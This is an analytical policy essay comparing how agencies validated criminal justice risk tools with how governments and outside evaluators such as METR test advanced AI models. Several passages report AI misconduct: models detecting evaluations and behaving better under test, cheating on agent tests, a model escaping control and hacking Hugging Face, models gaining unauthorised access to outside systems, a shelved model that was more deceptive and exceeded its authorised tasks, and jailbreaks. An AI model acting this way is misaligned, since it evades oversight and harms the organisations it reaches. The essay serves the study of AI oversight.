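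| **Age of the evidence** | cases to 2020, published 2021 | New York: people from 2009, published 2012 | people from 2011–12, tool in use until 2026 | releases to 2019, published 2024 | reports to 2018, published 2019 | audits at most a year old, by law |
| **Main fault** | 8 of 15 projects too small to test | more false alarms for Black defendants in Broward | two formulas swapped | scoring errors; racial disparities | wrong scores from faulty queries; items that permanently mark a family | few audits posted, many of them weak |
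| **Who found it** | Judicial Council | ProPublica | the inspectorate | the reviewers and the prison bureau's researchers | the county disclosed the first; the ACLU criticized the second | university researchers and the State Comptroller |
| **What changed** | no tool, as far as is known | courts in Wisconsin must see four warnings | swap repaired, then tool paused | errors corrected, disparities remain | no answer to the ACLU in the county's 2024 review | more money and staff for the regulator |

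Six cases can rule out some simple explanations, but they can't show how much each cause contributes in general.

### Lack of money

Small agencies need money for evaluation because few of them employ anyone who could do it. The Judicial Council of California made four recommendations on bias in 2023. One asked for lasting resources for data, and another asked for resources to pay for research help.

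But the most embarrassing errors had little to do with money. The First Step Act had a budget of $75 million in fiscal 2019, but the Justice Department still published the wrong points for three of PATTERN's items. The Dutch service could have found its swapped formulas by testing two fictional people. New York City's enforcement staff didn't consult the city's technology office, although they could have.

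States in the national scan reported more concern about personnel than about money at every stage where they used a tool. Respondents were often describing officers who didn't believe in the tools, rather than a shortage of statisticians. Some officers thought their own knowledge and the case file would lead to the same conclusion, and one respondent wrote that there was "no real effort put into completing" the assessments. More money for validation wouldn't fix that, and even a rigorous study has limited value if the scores were entered carelessly.

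In the same scan, 88 percent of states with unvalidated tools said they would ask for technical assistance, compared with 41 percent of states with validated tools.

### Lack of data, or of people

Poor records explain much more of what happened in California, and probably in many other places. Several North Carolina counties had case management systems that couldn't easily track risk scores, so staff kept the scores on paper or in Excel. The researchers there warned that pulling data from paper files can take too long for a validation to be practical. Poor records are partly a budget problem, because a county with more money could buy a better system.

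Better software doesn't help a county that arrests very few people. A survey by Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues, *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, can be used to estimate how many counties might have this problem. They sampled 428 counties, nationally representative of those with at least 25,000 people, and 302 answered at least one question. About 48 percent of all such counties used pretrial risk assessment, as did 44 percent of the 1,022 with populations up to 100,000. Roughly 450 of the 770 or so counties that had a tool were therefore in this smaller group.

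More than half of the counties with a tool are therefore fairly small, and many would struggle to collect several hundred usable cases in three years. Yet the group of smaller counties has only 17 percent of the population the survey covered, so small samples may affect most counties that use these tools but probably not most of the people scored. A state can also study its counties together, as the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research did for the PSA after earlier validations in Bernalillo County.

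Neither shortage explains the failures elsewhere. Dutch officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and Wisconsin had a statewide tool and four years to study it. An implementation check, which would have caught the Dutch error, needs no outcome data.

### Lack of independence

People outside the responsible agency found many of the faults in the table. This suggests that independence matters, but it may also be because an agency that finds its own mistake can fix it without telling anyone. Insiders can find serious errors too, as shown by the agencies that published their own findings, such as California's Judicial Council and the federal prison bureau.

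In these cases, outsiders were more useful than developers because they examined different things. ProPublica compared false alarms, and the Dutch inspectorate read the code. Biased reporting by developers was not the main problem. COMPAS's vendor reported about the same AUC as everyone else, and OxRec's developer published disappointing figures for its own tool.

Independence alone didn't guarantee a sound evaluation. Florida State University was independent of COMPAS's vendor but described the tool's poor predictions of missed hearings as highly accurate. New York City law requires independent auditors for hiring tools, and some of them tested the tools on randomly generated scores. The outsiders who found the most had access to code or individual records, and enough time to study them.

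### No consequence for failing

SB 36 and Local Law 144 both let an agency or employer keep using a tool after publishing a bad result. This could explain most of the cases, but it is hard to test because none of the six tools had to reach a minimum accuracy to stay in use, so there is no case with such a rule for comparison.

The First Step Act obliges the Attorney General to reduce disparities as well as measure them. The reviewers' findings led the Justice Department to correct scores and adopt new weights, which is more than happened in California. But the racial disparities remained, partly because no shared set of weights could remove them. The yearly reviews also fell behind schedule. The legal duty to respond seems to have helped with errors that the department knew how to fix.

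Agencies also sometimes act when no penalty forces them to. One North Carolina county replaced its version of the Virginia tool with the PSA after an outside validation found that the old tool wasn't predicting risk accurately across race and gender. County officials could understand the result and had another tool available.

In several cases, a better explanation than those above is that nobody was responsible for doing the relevant check. The Dutch service had nobody in charge of its algorithms, and a New York agency that didn't regard facial recognition as AI had no reason to put anyone in charge of testing it as AI. By contrast, the law required a yearly review of PATTERN, and the first reviewers soon found errors. But after any failure it is easy to name a check that somebody should have been told to do. The explanation is therefore more convincing for implementation checks and calibration,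 which are routine, than for ProPublica's comparison of false alarms, which few evaluators were making at the time.

### If most of the tools work, does it matter?

Most of the validations that agencies completed found the tools moderately accurate. All four tools that California could test did better than chance, and the studies of COMPAS, OxRec and PATTERN found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.80 for general reoffending. Perhaps the agencies that skipped validation would have found similar accuracy, and their neglect did little harm.

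*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) makes a strong case for the tools themselves. It responds to the Pretrial Justice Institute, which supported such tools until 2020 and then called for their abolition. Judges have to estimate risk with or without a tool, often in a few minutes, and decades of research show that statistical predictions are more accurate than unaided human ones. The paper therefore argues that a tool should only have to predict risk more accurately than judges do. It adds that a biased formula is easier to correct than a biased judge.

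They are probably right that the tools can rank people by risk. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2019) also concluded that pretrial tools can separate people into groups with meaningfully different chances of success, although their AUCs sometimes fall below the "fair" level. A well-studied tool such as the PSA probably won't have a disastrous AUC in a county that skips its own validation.

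However, an AUC can't reveal some serious faults. Suppose Yolo County's software added two points to everyone's score. People with 1 or 2 points would move from low to moderate risk, and people with 4 or 5 would move from moderate to high. The AUC would stay the same, because everyone would stay in the same order. The failure rates for each band would change, but an evaluator who didn't know the expected rates might attribute the difference to local conditions. Real errors are less uniform, but PATTERN's AUCs also barely changed when the reviewers' corrections moved 11 percent of prisoners into a different risk category.

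Small validation studies also can't show much about how well a tool predicts violence. Desmarais and colleagues note that usually no more than 3 percent of people released before trial are rearrested for a violent crime. At a rate of 2 percent, a study of 200 people would include four such arrests. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.68 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.97, so the tool could be worse than chance or almost perfect. National studies have enough cases to show that tools can predict violence, but they don't show that a particular county's tool does.

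Desmarais and colleagues want agencies to go beyond an AUC by testing whether different officers give the same person the same score and regularly checking for differences between groups. The hand-scoring mistakes at the federal prison bureau show how much testing for consistency between officers can matter.

A standard validation also can't show that a tool outperforms a judge, because that requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool. Desmarais and colleagues cite several such studies in which fewer people stayed in jail after judges began using the scores. Among the six cases, Allegheny County's evaluation is the clearest attempt at such a comparison, and it found a modest improvement.

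Such comparisons can also show that a tool has hardly any effect. The Appeal reports that in Kentucky cases the law professor Megan Stevenson studied, the risk tools recommended immediate release without bail for 90 percent of defendants, but judges followed that recommendation in 29 percent of cases. When judges often ignore the scores, that limits both the harm from wrong scores and the benefit of accurate ones.

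## Government evaluation of advanced AI

Governments have set up specialist bodies to test advanced AI, whereas most agencies in the six cases had no comparable body to rely on. The main ones at the end of 2026 are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. The first two test mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a chemical weapon.

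### The three bodies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official page.

In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compared the center with its British counterpart. Neither can order a developer to do anything, but the EU's AI Office can. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents and test a model through its interface or source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act delayed these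 enforcement powers until August 2026.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | about $15 million in fiscal 2026 | almost six times CAISI's, or nearly $90 million | part of the European Commission's; about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help |
| **Staff** | less than a third of the UK institute's | more than three times CAISI's | more than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
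| **Legal powers** | none over developers | none over developers | documents, testing, withdrawal, fines |
| **Access to models** | voluntary agreements | voluntary agreements | can compel it |
| **Published evaluations** | a Chinese model, GLM-5.2; officials reportedly paused reports in June 2026 | its own reports, and findings in developers' reports | the Act doesn't require any |

CAISI's budget is smaller than the $16.5 million that Los Angeles's court received from California's pretrial program in one year, although that money also paid for services. IFP, a think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

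IFP estimates that everything the administration has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field. It estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which have much stronger hacking abilities than earlier models.

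IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so its estimate may be too high. But Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, says it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill would provide $20 million. Congress had given CAISI $10 million a year for three years in a row, and the rest of its current funding is a loan from another federal fund.

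CAISI has expertise but less control over its own affairs. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

### The US framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days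 before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end before the partners get the model, and the partners may get it well before the public does. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order lists NIST's director only among the officials to consult and doesn't mention CAISI. It also bars reading its provisions as authorizing a mandatory license.

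On June 12, Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. An essay from the Harvard Law Review questions whether the export rules cover this action. A rule on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have been a clearer route, but the same administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

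The models returned on July 1. OpenAI had begun a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, limited to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer can treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but the sequence of events supports its argument. Conner (2026) makes a similar case in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, but also wrote the think tank's article, so the two aren't independent support.

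Officials finished the framework by August 1 and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of it, citing people briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were essentially relying on memory for the framework's contents.

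The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the list of participants and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's index, reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, including a seven-page framework dated July 31.

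The government is withholding that document partly under the exemption for classified information. But according to The Next Web, an official had told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified and that only the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage were secret. The document may contain some classified details, or somebody may have classified it later. There are good reasons to hide test questions from hackers and developers, but those reasons don't obviously apply to the procedure for deciding whether a company may release its product.

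### What the bills would ask of a regulator

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The skills the regulator would need differ greatly from one proposal to another.

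| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | government evaluators inside the companies | independent verification organizations | independent verification organizations |
| **Rule for release** | model must meet government standards | government must approve | no binding federal safety standards |
| **What the regulator must do well** | test models, write standards, measure how fast abilities grow | judge other people's tests, decide on each release | judge other people's tests, justify any decision to block |

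The SAFE AI Act would be the hardest of the three bills to carry out. Its evaluators would have to test each model before the company used it, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, which would require tests whose results can be compared from one model to the next. The other two bills would need fewer government testers, but someone would still have to recognize a bad test. New York City's consumer department had that job under Local Law 144 and missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found.

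The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that an earlier proposal's requirement to test before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It also suggested that the government could test faster and more independently by doing the work itself, since there are only about five leading developers. This small number is an advantage over Local Law 144, under which nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool.

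Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. CAISI received its current name only about 18 months before the bill appeared.

### Dependence on the developer

In several of the six cases, the agency or auditor had to rely on the developer or vendor for evidence or data. Government evaluators of advanced AI probably face the same dependence wherever their access is voluntary, as it largely is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not cover every leading developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind,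 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Commerce later removed the web page section describing the agreements and gave no explanation.

Access was also uneven inside the government. The agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

Evaluators that depend on developers for access have still reported bad news. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute, but none found by CAISI. Both bodies rely on voluntary access, so the difference probably has more to do with money, staff and freedom to publish than with access.

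However, the developers write these reports and could leave out findings they dislike. The UK institute also depends on American companies for the most important models. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute, the best-funded of the three bodies, could lose early access even if no developer wanted that.

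The EU has the strongest protection against this problem because it can compel access, but in practice it too begins with the developer's own account. Companies that signed a 2025 code of practice send safety reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, which can investigate further if a report is inadequate.

Evaluators don't depend on developers for access to open models. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without an agreement because Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, let anyone download it. But an evaluator that has to wait for a model's release can't prevent it.

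### Stale results

Much of the evidence for OxRec and PATTERN was years old. Evaluations of advanced AI will probably become outdated much faster, because developers replace models within months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Testing every three years, as California requires for its pretrial tools, would miss most models.

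The safeguards change too. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK institute reported that its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. That is encouraging, but the older result would have been a very poor guide to the newer model.

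An evaluation result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. IFP points out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. If someone builds better scaffolding in March, a test from January may understate what the model can do.

Evaluators can, however, get results quickly. PATTERN's reviewers had to wait three years after prisoners were released to see who was rearrested. GPT-5.6 received government clearance 12 days after its limited preview. How much testing officials did in that time isn't public, but they could at least question the model and read its answers the same day. IFP also expects many tests to last for years before they need major updates. An agency with enough staff could therefore repeat them for each new version, so stale results are more a problem of capacity than of method.

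### Almost no disasters to count

Small counties had too few missed court dates to validate a tool. Evaluators of advanced AI have almost no AI-caused catastrophes to compare predictions against, so they can't calculate an AUC or check calibration. They instead measure possible precursors, such as whether a model can break into a test network. Nobody knows what rate of serious real attacks to expect from a given score.

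Running more tests helps with common failures but much less with rare ones. Suppose a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests. The highest failure rate *p* that fits this result at the usual 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.3 percent of the time. If people gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use.

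Catastrophes are rare, but less serious incidents could supply some of the missing data. In July 2026, as FedScoop reported, OpenAI admitted losing control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. One incident can't validate a test, but a record of many could show which test results tend to come before incidents. The US framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, though the government could add one.

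### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas risk tools calculate the same score whether or not anyone is validating them. This problem has no real parallel in the six cases.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Most risk tools have a lower AUC for predicting rearrest. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

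Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives some evidence that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. The model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. A model may therefore behave better in tests than it does elsewhere.

Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem because a model can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have, but it could still hide a skill or cheat. CAISI's research blog has a post on cheating in tests of AI agents, and IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem. Scores can therefore be too low or too high, and checking them takes skilled labor, which CAISI is short of. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that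 such experts are hard to recruit because private companies pay them more.

### The tested model and the released one

The Dutch probation service had a validation of OxRec's formula, but its software used a different formula. The equivalent mistake with advanced AI would be to test one version of a model and release another, or to test a model without the safeguards it will have when released.

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, so its safety depended partly on whether users could get around its restrictions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government forced it offline after a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon. If so, the warning came from another company after release, even though CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the government acted. The public can't tell whether CAISI missed the jailbreak, found it and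 judged it minor, or tested something different.

An agency that has the staff can check a released model fairly easily by rerunning a sample of its earlier tests on the public version and comparing the answers. The earlier NIST agreements allowed access after release. The June order describes access only before release, so it doesn't by itself provide for this check.

Government evaluation is harder to apply to a model's use inside the company. Developers often use a model on their own projects before anyone outside sees it, and the order's 30-day period relates to the model's release to partners. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can do harm outside the company during this internal use. Of the three bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring tests before internal use.

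### Consequences without a published standard

The US government took two models off the market within two weeks of announcing a voluntary framework that disclaims any licensing power. Such a framework would seem likely to have the same weakness as California's SB 36, which lets a county keep using a tool after a bad validation. No agency in the six cases acted as fast as the US government did. The Dutch service took about seven months to pause OxRec after inspectors reported their first findings.

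Transformer describes the decision as a contest for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests carried little weight. The decision was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Some officials may have had classified evidence that justified it, but developers can't learn from a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat another company the same way.

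The administration also made it harder to compare its decisions with the evidence. In June it told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. A Republican senator wrote to the White House about the reported pause (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI has since published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so either the pause ended or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

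The EU comes closer to linking an evaluation result to a consequence, because the AI Act sets out duties in public and attaches fines to them. But by December 2026 those enforcement powers had been available for only four months, which is too short to judge them.

In the clearest recent case of a test blocking a release, the developer ran the test itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

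None of the developers in the six cases is known to have held back a tool because of its own tests, but OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, which is better evidence of seriousness than a published safety policy would be. The decision also shows why developers' testing is hard to replace, since developers have the model first and can fix it before anyone else is exposed.

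Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failing. One shelved model doesn't show how many others passed when they shouldn't have, or whether a company in financial trouble would make the same choice. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also found that a risk report from Anthropic was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. A government evaluator could help most by repeating a sample of such tests, including on models the developer has decided to release.

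## Outside evaluators of advanced AI

Governments also use outside evaluators, because few people can assess the most capable AI models and most agencies can't hire enough of those who can. An outside organization can build one team and share its work with several governments. The nonprofit METR belongs to a NIST consortium, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

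An outside evaluator can compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR had access to internal models, which rival companies don't normally show each other. The cost is modest by government standards. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, a third of CAISI's budget.

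The drawback of pooling is that one evaluator's mistake can affect many tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

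### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "evaluator" and "auditor" for at least three different jobs:

| Job | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | the model, computing power, skilled testers |
| Reviewing a safety case | Does the developer's evidence support its claim that the risk is acceptable? | the full argument and the data behind it |
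| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what it promised? | written rules, logs, interviews with staff |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. METR has reviewed several from Anthropic. It also tests systems, and it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

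Auditing compliance can require much less knowledge of AI than assessing a model. Anthropic has used filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't cover contractors' chats until April 2026. An ordinary auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of user groups with a list of where the filters ran. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, and most news coverage missed it.

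### Payment and access

METR is funded by donations, which makes it less financially dependent on the AI companies it evaluates than New York City's hiring-tool auditors are on employers, who normally pay them. But METR still relies on the companies for free access to their models, and until recently each review had its own terms.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw five passages omitted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

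On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the METR team had six people and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

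On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Deep access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and in May had tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

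### METR's October review

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, 2026. It has 186 pages and covers the company's models up to July 15. One section concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, of which these carry most of the weight:

- Anthropic's models probably don't have strong abilities that they are hiding.
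- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment in all situations that Anthropic has missed.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations could also escape notice, but the expected harm is low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind.

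The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

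The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

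How long a conclusion of low risk will last depends on why the risk is low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, safeguards that fail to stop it, and enough ability to do the damage. The chance of a catastrophe is then the product of the three chances. The numbers below are invented.

| | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Able to cause a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, good evidence of alignment | 2% | 40% | 1% | 0.008% |
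| Weak model, poor evidence | 20% | 40% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Strong model, good evidence | 2% | 40% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Strong model, poor evidence | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% |

The risk from the weak model is tiny even if the evidence of its alignment is poor. If the evidence for the strong model is poor, its risk could be 4 percent, which almost nobody would call low. If METR is right that safety comes mostly from limited ability, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

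### What could an agency without specialists have concluded?

By reading the public report carefully, such an agency could have learned that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk and that there was a gap in the biological filters.

Ordinary checking can also expose careless evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report used a survey about model use to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with the survey responses could have caught this mistake. It takes more experience to raise METR's other objections, such as the point that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

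A generalist could not have judged whether Anthropic's alignment tests would catch a model that behaved well only because it recognized the tests. The agency would probably have agreed with METR that risk was low, but mistakenly credited the safeguards and training that take up much of the argument. With only the public version, it would also have overrated the monitoring. Both mistakes would have been harmless in July but could be serious with a stronger model.

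METR also had evidence from outside the report, because it had tested the model itself. Those tests led it to agree in May that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. An agency that only reads what a developer submits has no independent evidence of this kind.

An agency that lacks the capacity to assess an AI model could still read METR's review in an hour or two and draw a practical policy from it, such as asking for a new assessment whenever a model becomes much more capable. This is the best argument for outside evaluators, provided that their reviews are trustworthy and public.

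### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

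The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings and stays only if the company allows it.

The objection about social ties is weaker, because METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator. In May and October it criticized the evidence in Anthropic's reports, and in November it also questioned one of the company's judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The COMPAS studies also suggest that an evaluator's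 ties may affect its choice of questions more than the answers it reports, so a second evaluator with different ties would still be useful.

That November work also shows the limits of better access. METR received extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how far the conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

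### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and that legislation could follow.

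After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced deadlines for AI companies, which originally had none (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

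The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. The gap is not a serious problem in itself, and it could help. An auditor who sees a draft rule such as "monitor agents appropriately" can point out that nobody could check it, and suggest "log every session and review all flagged ones within a day". But an auditor who helps write the rules may later be reluctant to report that they are inadequate. Some auditors of hiring tools had a similar conflict of interest after organizing their clients' data.

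The bigger problem is that companies would be audited against their own internal standards. Six companies could write six different sets, and the one with the weakest rules would pass most easily. A clean audit would show that a company had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were any good. California's SB 36 has much the same gap.

"Auditor" is also a loose term here. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of fulfilling the Accord. Reviewing a safety case is valuable, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a filter had been off for 11 months.

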